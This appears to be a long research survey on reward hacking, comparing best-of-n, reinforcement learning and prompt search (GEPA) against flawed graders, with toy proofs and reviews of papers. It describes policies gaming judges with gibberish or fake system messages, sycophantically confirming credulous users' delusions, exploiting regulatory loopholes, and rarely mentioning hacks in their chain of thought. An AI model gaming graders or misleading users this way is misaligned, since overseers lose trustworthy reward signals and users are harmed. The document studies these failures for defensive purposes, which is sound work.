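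Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with *policy tilting*, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Tilting gives each response a weight proportional to e^(βr), where r is its proxy score and β sets the strength of optimization. With β = 1, three responses scoring 0, 1 and 2 would get weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. The fits were almost identical to those for best-of-n, at 99.1% for the smallest proxy and 97.0% for the largest. But tilting only reweighted the same 8,192 responses. It didn't train a policy and couldn't produce new responses. Its agreement with best-of-n is therefore weak evidence about training, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

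### From a best-of-n curve to a training run

There are theoretical reasons to expect best-of-n and reinforcement learning to agree to some extent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n becomes equivalent to KL-constrained reinforcement learning in the limit, and another that best-of-n suffers reward hacking when n is large. But the equivalence applies to the ideal solution to the training problem, which a real training run may not reach.

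Best-of-n is an imperfect guide to training partly because it uses only the ranking of outputs, while training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the outputs a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times as long. A flaw that best-of-n exploits immediately might therefore take training a long time to amplify. The same reward model can also separate one policy's outputs well and another's badly. The theorem doesn't include GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group, but Razin and colleagues report that its implications also held in experiments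 with GRPO.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that success in best-of-n didn't guarantee success in training. Across 113 reward models, scores on the paper's benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16. But in PPO runs with 17 reward models, training often failed to improve the policy when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. The paper measured performance on ordinary tasks, not overoptimization.

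Reinforcement learning can also find exploits that best-of-n is very unlikely to sample. For example, if an exploit combines three habits that each appear independently in 1% of outputs, all three appear together in one output in a million. Best-of-1,000 then has about a 0.1% chance of sampling the full exploit on a given prompt. But if each habit earns a little reward by itself, reinforcement learning can make them common one at a time until they appear together. A best-of-n curve that never turns down is therefore only limited reassurance about reinforcement learning.

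A curve that does turn down is more informative because it shows that the proxy overrates outputs the policy already produces. The 2022 results suggest that training will cause a similar decline at a similar proxy score, provided the policy, prompts and grader stay the same. The curve doesn't show at which step or KL divergence this will happen, or whether a much larger policy would find a worse exploit.

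None of these experiments included prompt search, and Gao and colleagues did not list it with beam search and the other methods they thought worth testing. There is no particular reason to expect prompt search to follow either curve, since a single edit can move a policy by several nats and the next may undo it. The comparison between proxy and gold reward would be easier to extend to prompt search, because it needs only both scores after each prompt revision and a training run against the same grader.

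## When a stronger optimizer does more harm: a five-output example

Gao and colleagues showed how two optimizers behaved against the same reward models, but not that a stronger optimizer always does more harm. Wang and colleagues build this broader idea into their *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. In their account, a grader compresses a rich goal into a simple score, so outputs of very different quality can get the same score. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards outputs the grader overrates, because high scores are easier to get there. If this always happened, the damage from a gamed prompt would be a minimum estimate of the damage from training.

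Wahi tests the idea in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* with two short proofs and two examples small enough to check by hand. The probabilities and rewards are invented, so the examples can show whether an argument is valid but not how often reward hacking occurs.

### What distance and reach can prove

Let the *proxy gap* g(π) of a policy π be its average proxy reward minus its average gold reward, with both on the same scale. Let d(π) be its KL divergence from the starting policy. (In Gao and colleagues' curves, d was the square root of this quantity.)

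Wahi's first proposition is about distance. Suppose the gap at distance d is never larger than ε(d), where ε is a function that never decreases. If a method can't move the policy farther than D, the largest gap G among the policies it can reach satisfies

G ≤ ε(D)

Limiting the distance therefore limits the possible error, but this is useful only if we know ε. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assumption always holds with ε(d) = 1, which rules out nothing. A larger D allows a larger gap, but the policies the optimizer can reach may not have one.

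The other proposition compares two methods, A and B, which can reach the sets of policies Π_A and Π_B:

If Π_A ⊆ Π_B, then G_A ≤ G_B

If B can reach every policy that A can, A's worst policy is also available to B, so B's worst case is at least as bad as A's. This would apply to prompts and training if training could reproduce every policy that a prompt can produce, but that isn't guaranteed. For example, the "root cause" edit moved the summarizer by 1.99 nats, so a training run limited to 1 nat could not reproduce the resulting policy.

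Neither proposition predicts what an optimizer will find, because optimizers maximize the proxy reward, not the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Suppose method A can reach only an output with a proxy reward of 0.9 and a gold reward of 0, while method B can also reach one that scores 1 on both. The largest gap is 0.9 for both methods, but a perfect optimizer would get a gold reward of 0 under A and 1 under B. Real optimizers can also miss the best policy they can reach, and a larger set of policies may be harder to search.

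### A short move that does more damage than a long one

In Wahi's counterexample, a policy produces three outputs with equal probability. All three have a gold reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second output a 1. The starting gap is therefore 1/3.

Method A can keep the starting policy or change the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Method B can keep the starting policy or change them to 0.333, 0.400 and 0.267. The two moves have these divergences:

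A: 0.7 × ln 2.1 + 0.3 × ln 0.45 ≈ 0.280 nats

B: 0.4 × ln 1.2 + 0.267 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.013 nats

A moves about 20 times as far as B, but away from the overrated output, which reduces the gap to 0.15. The largest gap A can reach is therefore the 1/3 it started with. B's tiny move is towards the overrated output and raises the gap to 0.4. Gold reward is 0 throughout, so the example is only about the size of the grader's error, not a fall in quality.

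### Five outputs and two flawed graders

Wahi's larger example has five outputs and two proxies, each with a different flaw.

| Output | Starting probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Feature f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | −1 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

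Three methods optimize against each proxy. Best-of-n uses up to 4,096 samples. Policy tilting, the idealized form of reinforcement learning described earlier, uses strengths λ from 0 to 20. The third method, a stand-in for prompt search, has one parameter, t. It multiplies each probability by e^(t × f), rescales the results to sum to 1, and uses the t between −2 and 2 that gives the highest proxy reward. Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts work this way.

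The methods end with these average rewards:

| | Proxy A | Gold under A | Proxy B | Gold under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| Prompt-like dial | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.870 | 0.042 |
| Tilting, λ = 20 | 0.923 | 0.398 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

### When the error is on rare outputs

Proxy A overrates outputs d and e, which together make up 4% of what the starting policy produces. An ordinary check would still make Proxy A look accurate, because its average score is within 0.01 of the average gold reward and its correlation with gold reward is 0.93. A sample of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of not containing e.

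*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports a simulation of the same problem in which only one in a hundred labels drawn from the starting model fell on a bad state. Adding more of these labels barely improved the result, but deliberately spreading 64 labels over rare states removed nearly all the loss.

Best-of-n at first improves the work under proxy A. Gold reward rises to 0.680 at n = 8, then declines, and from n = 87 it is lower than at the start. Output e has the highest proxy score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the samples. The chance of this is 1 − 0.995^n, which reaches one half at

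n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 ≈ 138.3

so it takes 139 samples to have an even chance of drawing e. By then, gold reward is down to 0.251, and it approaches 0.100 as n grows. The decline starts much earlier because d is overrated too, and 17 samples give an even chance of drawing d or e. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses errors of this kind, on responses that are rare under the starting policy, to prove a limit on how well best-of-n can perform.

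The prompt-like method ends with a much better gold reward, 0.603. Wahi credits both its restricted direction and its limited budget, but the direction alone offers little protection. The method ends with the best result only because the budget stops it early. If t could go up to 5, the optimizer would choose 5, and gold reward would end at 0.293, below the starting value. The method also does worse than best-of-n at about the same distance. At t = 2 it has moved 1.22 nats, while best-of-9 moves 1.21 nats and has a gold reward of 0.678.

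### When the error is on a common output

Proxy B's main error is on output a, which is worthless but makes up half of the starting policy's outputs. This flaw is much easier to notice because the proxy's correlation with gold reward is −0.43. It is also easy to exploit, since best-of-4 is enough to lower gold reward to 0.051.

The prompt-like method now moves t in the opposite direction, to −2, and gold reward falls to 0.042. The shift is only 0.44 nats, about a third as large as under proxy A, but it raises the share of a from 50% to 92%, so a tight budget gives little protection when the exploit is already common.

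Tilting at λ = 20 ends with a higher proxy reward than the prompt-like method and also a higher gold reward, 0.095, because it can treat each output separately. Output c is good and scores almost as well as a, so it keeps about 11% of the probability under tilting. The prompt-like method can't raise a without suppressing c, whose share falls from 16% to 0.5%. The more flexible optimizer therefore does less harm here, although its gold reward would also fall to 0.042 if λ rose to about 37.

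Training may therefore do less damage than a prompt search that does serious damage, or more than one that does little because it stopped before reaching a rare exploit. The difference depends on where the grader's errors are and how far each method optimizes.

### How little a distance limit rules out

Wahi also gives a version of the distance limit that doesn't require knowing ε. Suppose the grader's error on any single output always falls within a range of width M. Then

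|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(d/2)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Best-of-16 has a divergence of at most 1.84 nats, by the formula given earlier, so the bound is M × √0.92, or 0.96M. But no policy can change the average error by more than M anyway, so the bound rules out only the last 4% of the range. From n = 20 it rules out nothing. To keep the change below 0.1M, a developer would have to stay within 0.02 nats, and best-of-2 can already move 0.19.

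The bound is loose in some cases and nearly tight in others. Under proxy A, where M is 1, best-of-16 changes the gap by 0.24, far less than the 0.96 allowed. Under proxy B, where M is 0.95, the prompt-like method changes the gap by 0.39, close to the 0.44 allowed, because its small shift goes directly to the proxy's error.

The bound also requires errors of limited size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large ones are not rare enough, proxy reward can rise without limit while KL divergence stays close to zero. For example, making a one-in-a-million exploit a thousand times as common adds only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. If a reward model gave that exploit 10,000 points, the average reward would rise by about 10. A judge that marks from 1 to 10 can't make an error that large, and scores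 from the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined were mostly consistent with light tails.

Small errors don't guarantee safety either, because their relation to quality matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the two to be correlated. They showed that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, the average quality of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

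m × Cov(quality, score) / Var(score)

The covariance is positive under these conditions, so quality keeps rising as the threshold rises. Proxy A easily meets the variance condition, since gold reward varies about seven times as much as the error, yet best-of-n still ends at 0.100. This happens because proxy A's worst errors are concentrated among its highest scores, which a joint normal distribution with these variances doesn't allow. A developer who measures only the variances or the overall correlation could miss this.

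### The shapes a gold reward curve can take

Gold reward doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four possible patterns for best-of-n and similar methods:

- Gold reward improves throughout.
- It improves and then declines, which the paper calls reward hacking.
- It declines and then improves, which the paper calls "reward grokking".
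- It declines from the beginning.

The pattern depends on how gold reward changes along the proxy's ranking, from the lowest-scoring output to the highest, and the paper classifies cases by whether gold reward is rising or falling at each end. By this rule, both of Wahi's proxies fit the reward hacking pattern, because gold reward rises at the bottom of each ranking and falls at the top. But under proxy B, best-of-n does harm from the second sample, which lowers gold reward from 0.309 to 0.179. The curve does peak, but at about half a sample, which no real system can draw.

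The paper also goes too far in stating that the curve can change direction only once if gold reward is bounded. Suppose we add a sixth output to Wahi's five, with a probability of one in a million, the highest score under proxy A and a gold reward of 1. Gold reward under best-of-n would still peak near n = 8 and fall to about 0.1 by n = 2,000, but would then climb towards 1 once n reached several million. The claim holds when gold reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Checking this condition requires gold scores for the proxy's highest-ranked outputs, including rare ones.

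### Why an edit limit is not a limit on behaviour

In prompt search, developers usually limit changes to the prompt's text rather than how far the policy moves, as in Wahi's production system. These limits make edits easier to review, but the distance bound doesn't apply to them. A single edit can replace a long passage, many small edits can add up to a large change, and even one short sentence can greatly change a model's behaviour.

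Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave models 100 scenarios with a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action under a neutral system prompt. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Even if the true starting rate was 1%, a rise to 98% is a divergence of at least 4.4 nats, more than best-of-200 can produce. The experiment had no grader, so it shows how far a sentence can move a policy but doesn't measure how often prompts game judges.

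The same sentence raised the unsafe rate of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano only from 4% to 7%. When the earlier actions were all safe, no model chose an unsafe action in more than 8% of scenarios. An edit's effect therefore can't be predicted from its length alone, because it also depends on the model and the model's inputs.

The kind of edit matters too. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared rewording a question with changing its layout or order or adding an irrelevant sentence, all without changing the correct answer. Among edits of similar size, rewording changed the agents' final answers about 20 percentage points more often. These were edits to individual questions, not to standing instructions, but they show that the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In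 models of up to 4 billion parameters, it found that the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning moved farther apart from layer to layer.

Real prompts can also produce rare outputs that the dial in Wahi's example can't isolate. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that prompts of at most four tokens could make some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely. The experiment tested single tokens rather than whole answers, but it suggests that keeping a prompt short doesn't rule out rare exploits.

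Wahi recommends recording a prompt's total length and cumulative changes, and measuring how much behaviour drifts on a separate set of inputs. Only a measurement of behaviour could provide the d in the distance bound, and calculating d exactly requires output probabilities that providers of hosted models may not share.

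## Prompt search and reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards

Wahi's five-output example represented prompt search as a single adjustable setting. In practice, a language model writes the new instructions, and the exploits it finds depend on how it searches. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared a real prompt search with reinforcement learning on deliberately exploitable rewards. They ran the prompt search with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a program from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025).

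### How GEPA searches

GEPA splits its training examples into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a selection set, on which it compares prompts. It scores the starting prompt on the selection set and then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one prompt from the pool of prompts it has kept so far.
2. It runs the policy with this prompt on a small batch from the feedback set. The grader returns a score and, where possible, a written explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria.
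3. A language model reads the prompt, the outputs, the scores and the explanations, works out what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch and discards it if the average score hasn't risen.
5. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the revised prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. Unlike the search in Wahi's production system, GEPA has no limit on the size of an edit and no reviewer who can reject one.

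To choose a prompt to revise in step 1, GEPA first finds the prompts that score highest on each example in the selection set. It drops any that another prompt dominates and samples from the rest in proportion to how many examples they lead on. If prompt A leads on seven of ten examples and prompt B on the other three, GEPA revises B 30% of the time, even if B's average is much lower. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt. The rule may also help a search find exploits, because a prompt that fools the grader on only a few kinds of input can stay in the pool long enough for later revisions to build on it.

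### Three rewards with known flaws

Biddulph and Carroll's first environment uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Half of the questions include a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy reward is given for following the hint on those questions and for answering correctly on the rest. A policy that earned the full proxy reward would therefore get at most half of the questions right.

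In the second environment, simulated users describe false or speculative beliefs, such as that someone is tracking them. The policy also receives "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show whether the user followed AI advice without checking it or consulted professionals first. The reward is higher for agreeing with the trusting users, so the policy gets more reward by identifying who is credulous and confirming only their delusions. For sceptical users, the reward criteria include suggesting that they talk to a human. The environment imitates how training on user feedback can make a model sycophantic.

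The third environment is a word game in which the policy links words through familiar phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"). The policy must then criticize its own links, and a judge reads this criticism when deciding whether the links are valid. An honest criticism gives the judge reasons to reject a link, so the policy gets a higher reward by insisting that its work is correct.

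In the first two environments, the reward rule itself rewards bad behaviour, so even a flawless grader would reward it. Only the word game depends on a judge being easy to persuade, so it is the most similar to Wahi's vocabulary edit.

### Exploits in plain language

In all three environments, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking also described the hack. One prompt from the sycophancy environment explicitly told the policy to search the memories for signs of trust, classify the user as a sceptic or a believer, and then debunk the suspicion for a sceptic or confirm it for a believer.

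Biddulph and Carroll checked the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in the policies trained with reinforcement learning. Policies that hacked at similar rates mentioned the hack less consistently there. In the sycophancy environment, the policies sometimes admitted that they didn't believe the user's claims, but they very rarely mentioned that they treated more trusting users differently.

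This comparison favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a policy can hack without reasoning about it in writing. They note that hacks in coding tasks usually show up in the chain of thought, because such hacks take planning. Reading prompts may therefore have a smaller advantage in coding tasks.

Prompts can also have effects that their text doesn't reveal. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward so that GEPA looked for instructions that made a model fail. They also forbade instructions that contradicted the task. The search found a prompt that scattered irrelevant facts through an ordinary instruction. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses now ended with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of an answer. The ban on contradicting the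 task ruled out the obvious ways to cause failure. A reviewer who rejects every openly stated hack might push an ordinary prompt search towards obscure exploits in the same way.

### Deleting the exploit

Because the exploit is written in the prompt, a developer can try to delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove only the passages of each prompt that described hacking. In general, proxy reward and the hacking rate then fell, and true performance rose. The post announcing the paper gives the direction of these changes but not their size. Still, the deletions are stronger evidence than a reader's opinion of a prompt, because they show that the deleted passages caused at least some of the hacking.

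In a few cases, hacking fell but did not stop, because other passages in the prompt encouraged it indirectly. Some prompts still contained examples of the hacking behaviour. In one version of the multiple-choice environment, the hint was a fake grading script. A leftover line describing the policy as a system that interacts with grading scripts made it copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy environment, leftover advice to use technical jargon tended to make the policy support users' delusions with pseudoscience. None of these passages states a hack, so a developer needs to measure the policy's behaviour again after cleaning a prompt.

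Deleting text from the prompt can sometimes stop a hack that a model learned in training, too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by changing the test. During reinforcement learning, a line in the prompt pointed to this loophole, and the models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the line after training, hacking almost disappeared in both models. The weights had changed, but the hack still depended on the prompt. Ordinary training doesn't tie a hack to one removable line, so this result gives little reason to expect that editing a prompt will undo a hack learned that way.

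### What prompt search missed

In two of the three environments, reinforcement learning earned more reward than any optimized prompt. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that searching with a few large prompt edits may be less effective than making many small changes to the weights. Some of the extra reward may also have come from something other than hacking. In the multiple-choice environment, for example, a trained policy could earn more by correctly answering the questions that had no hints.

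Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing GEPA example outputs from a "teacher", a model already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning. The model that rewrites the prompts could then describe successful behaviour instead of discovering it. This helped even when the examples left out the teacher's chain of thought. Part of the original gap therefore existed because GEPA had missed better prompts. But a teacher is available only after a training run. The technique can help explain what a model learned in training, but a developer who wants a warning beforehand has to rely on GEPA without a teacher.

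The prompts GEPA produces can also omit a hack that the policy already uses. In an early version of the word game, the instructions asked for a ruthless criticism of each link, but the policy often wrote none, even before optimization. An instruction to skip the criticism would have added little reward, so GEPA selected only weakly for prompts that included one. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking the policy to list as many objections to each link as possible.

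This blind spot matters for predicting training because GEPA records only the changes that raise the score, not everything the policy does to earn it. If a policy already skips the criticism in 95% of its answers, an instruction to skip it can affect only the other 5%, but reinforcement learning can easily reinforce a hack that the policy already uses often. A developer who sees a clean-looking prompt could therefore miss one of the most likely failures in training. The developer would have to compare proxy and gold rewards before any optimization to catch it.

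### Loopholes in simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with three kinds of search that leave the model's weights unchanged. The researchers built 72 simulated environments around systems of rules. Thirty-two historical environments are based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the later amendments and tested whether a model would find the same loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fictional worlds.

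The policy reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan. It is not told to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and scores the outcome. A valid plan earns a reward of 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the other plans in its group. After each round, the system writes a patch for every loophole a plan exploited and adds it to the next prompt. Plans that violate a patch earn no reward, so the policy has to keep finding new loopholes.

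All the methods had the same budget of *rollouts*, each of which is one attempt at a task. Best-of-n spent the whole budget on the original policy at once, without patches. Iterative prompting gave the unchanged policy the growing list of patches. EvoPrompt had a language model combine and mutate a population of candidates. The main measure was recall, the share of known loopholes that a method found:

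| Recall (%) | Historical | Planted | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations. If each environment had ten loopholes, which is consistent with the rates, reinforcement learning found 196 of 320 and best-of-n found 172. Reinforcement learning was also the most precise, with 90.85% of its strategies matching a known loophole. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs.

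Reinforcement learning was level with EvoPrompt in the environments with planted loopholes and trailed best-of-n by 8.5 points in the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that planted loopholes are few and easy to exhaust, while real regulations favor a method that keeps adapting after each patch. This could explain why reinforcement learning lost its advantage, but not obviously why it fell so far behind. A policy trained only on the historical environments beat the policies trained on the planted and fictional environments by more than 15 points on each. That would rank it above every other method on both, but it had extra training on other environments and the figure is for its best checkpoint, so this is no longer a comparison at equal budgets.

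As in Biddulph and Carroll's first two environments, the flaws are in the rules rather than in a judge's biases. Recall measures how many loopholes a method finds but not how much harm they would do.

Prompt search might also miss hacks that training finds, because a prompt that states a hack openly could provoke a refusal and so earn a low score. When Liu and colleagues asked models outright for loopholes, the models often refused, but they almost never refused during reinforcement learning, where the prompt asked only for a high score. Training could teach the same behaviour without naming it. The policies in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments did follow prompts that stated hacks openly, so refusal probably depends on the model and on how harmful the request sounds.

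### Why the 25-fold gap belongs to one example

In one environment about social-media engagement in Liu and colleagues' paper, iterative prompting scored at most 720 points, while reinforcement learning scored roughly 18,000, about 25 times as many. Wahi cautions that this gap isn't a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning can hack than iterative prompting.

The ratio depends heavily on the scoring scale. Adding 1,000 points to every plan's score in that environment would keep the plans in the same order but lower the ratio from 25 to about 11. Iterative prompting was also the weakest method on the historical regulations. Across all 32 of those environments, reinforcement learning found 1.4 times as many known loopholes as iterative prompting and 1.1 times as many as best-of-n.

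### When prompt search learns faster

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks and got the opposite result to that of Liu and colleagues' historical test. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
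| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO gained 3.7. GEPA used most of its rollouts to compare prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples to reach its best results. GRPO clearly beat GEPA only on AIME, where its six-point lead amounts to about two of the 30 problems.

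GRPO made little progress on some of these tasks and lost a point on IFBench, so a better training set-up might have narrowed the gap. The main GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, though Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result when they trained all of the model's weights.

The rollout counts also don't reflect how much information each method gets from a rollout. GRPO gets a single number, while GEPA can also use a written explanation of what went wrong. The counts exclude calls to the model that reads these explanations and rewrites the prompt.

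These experiments weren't designed to study hacking, but this difference matters for gaming a judge. Suppose the judge in the complaint example explained a low mark with the comment that the summary "does not state the root cause". GEPA could turn that comment into an instruction after one batch. GRPO would use only the low mark, so the phrase would still have to appear in its samples. If a judge explains its verdicts, prompt search may therefore find its biases much sooner than reinforcement learning does.

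### What makes an optimizer weak or strong

Whether a method counts as "strong" depends on the task as well as the method. Liu and colleagues gave every method the same rollout budget, and reinforcement learning came first on real regulations but third on fictional ones. Wahi also cites work by Chang and Chen (2026) in which GRPO beat a simple prompt search on only some tasks.

Prompt search also varies in strength from one method to another. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent ran the whole search, deciding what to test and when to return to an earlier prompt. It beat GEPA on every task with the same number of calls to the policy, and both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the prompts. *AdaGEPA* (2026) improved GEPA by adapting its choice of feedback during the search. With half the rollouts, its prompts beat those from a full run of GEPA by 7.69 points on dialogues about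 familiar services and by 5.19 points on dialogues about unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues did not include GEPA or either of these newer methods when they compared prompt search with reinforcement learning.

The starting prompt can matter even more. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. A different prompt search reached 87.57% from the same start. Since GEPA can miss a legitimate improvement that large, it can also miss an exploit.

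A method is therefore "weak" or "strong" only for a given budget, type of feedback and task. Prompt search should do well when a short rule can describe the exploit and the grader's comments hint at it, as in the "root cause" example. Reinforcement learning has the advantage when an exploit is hard to put into words, or when the search has to continue after someone closes the first loopholes. The worst exploit training can produce may be at least as bad as the worst a prompt can produce, but a particular training run may never find it. A developer who uses prompt search to look for flaws before training should at least try several starting prompts and let the optimizer read the judge's reasons. If the search still finds nothing, that is some evidence that the judge has no exploits a prompt can describe, but much weaker evidence that it has none that training could reach through many small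 changes.

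## Predicting which flaw training will exploit first

A judge can have several flaws, and a training run usually exploits one before the others. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which one it would be. They started from a puzzling result in an earlier experiment on judges of mathematical answers.

### Two judges, only one exploited

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A program checked each answer against a reference, and a judge then reviewed the answers the program had rejected, because programs often miss correct answers written in an unusual form. The judges included a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers the program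 had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but worse in training. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose sharply while the gold reward from GPT-4o fell. The policy had begun to submit single symbols or long gibberish. With the original judge, rewards stayed close to the gold reward, and the best version of the policy averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% under the fine-tuned judge.

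The original judge was easier to fool than the fine-tuned judge with at least one type of worthless answer. Huang and colleagues tested both judges on 13 types, and the original judge accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time, twice the fine-tuned judge's rate. It also accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many judges, including leading commercial models, accept trivial answers that contain no solution.

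A judge could fail a static test badly and still not be exploited during a training run. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the policy may rarely have written the particular answers this judge would have accepted.

### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The first of these rates is the exploit's *propensity* and the second is the judge's *false-positive rate* for it. Their product is the exploit's *exposure*. Lyu and colleagues usually state exposure per training step, by multiplying it by the number of responses in the step:

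rewarded exploits per step = responses × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a training step has 256 responses. An exploit that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 15% of the time earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.15, or about 1.5 rewards per step. One that appears in only 1% of responses but that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should learn it first. If the judge accepted the common exploit 30% of the time, that exploit would earn about 3.1 and the order would reverse, even though the rare exploit would still have three times the false-positive rate.

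Exposure should also help predict when training will exploit a flaw. If an exploit starts becoming much more common after the policy has received a roughly fixed number of rewards for it, doubling the exposure should halve the time before that happens.

On this account, the risk depends on the policy as well as the judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental example. Around step 400 of GRPO training with GPT-4o as the judge, one 4-billion-parameter policy jumped from about 5% to about 95% judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions. It had found a formatting style that the judge scored highly, and only 6.7% of the responses judged correct contained the reference answer. Three other models looked normal, as did runs with other reward mixtures.

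### Setting the propensities by hand

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems with whole-number answers, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. A program that the policy never saw supplied the gold reward by comparing final answers with the references. The program agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

They tracked 14 types of worthless answer, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues' tests. The types include lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, text made to look like a system message, and an opening phrase with no solution after it. For each type, they chose one fixed example and recorded how often each of seven judges accepted it across 471 problems. The judges already had these flaws, unlike judges in experiments that deliberately inject a bias.

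Before training, the policy almost never wrote such answers unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses belonged to any of the 14 types. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the policy would have been rewarded for such answers fewer than 0.03 times per step on average. Control runs that started from a policy without added exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities artificially. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with worthless ones. Each type of worthless answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every type had each share once. This separated propensity from the judge's preferences. However, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were worthless answers, far more than would be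 expected in real data.

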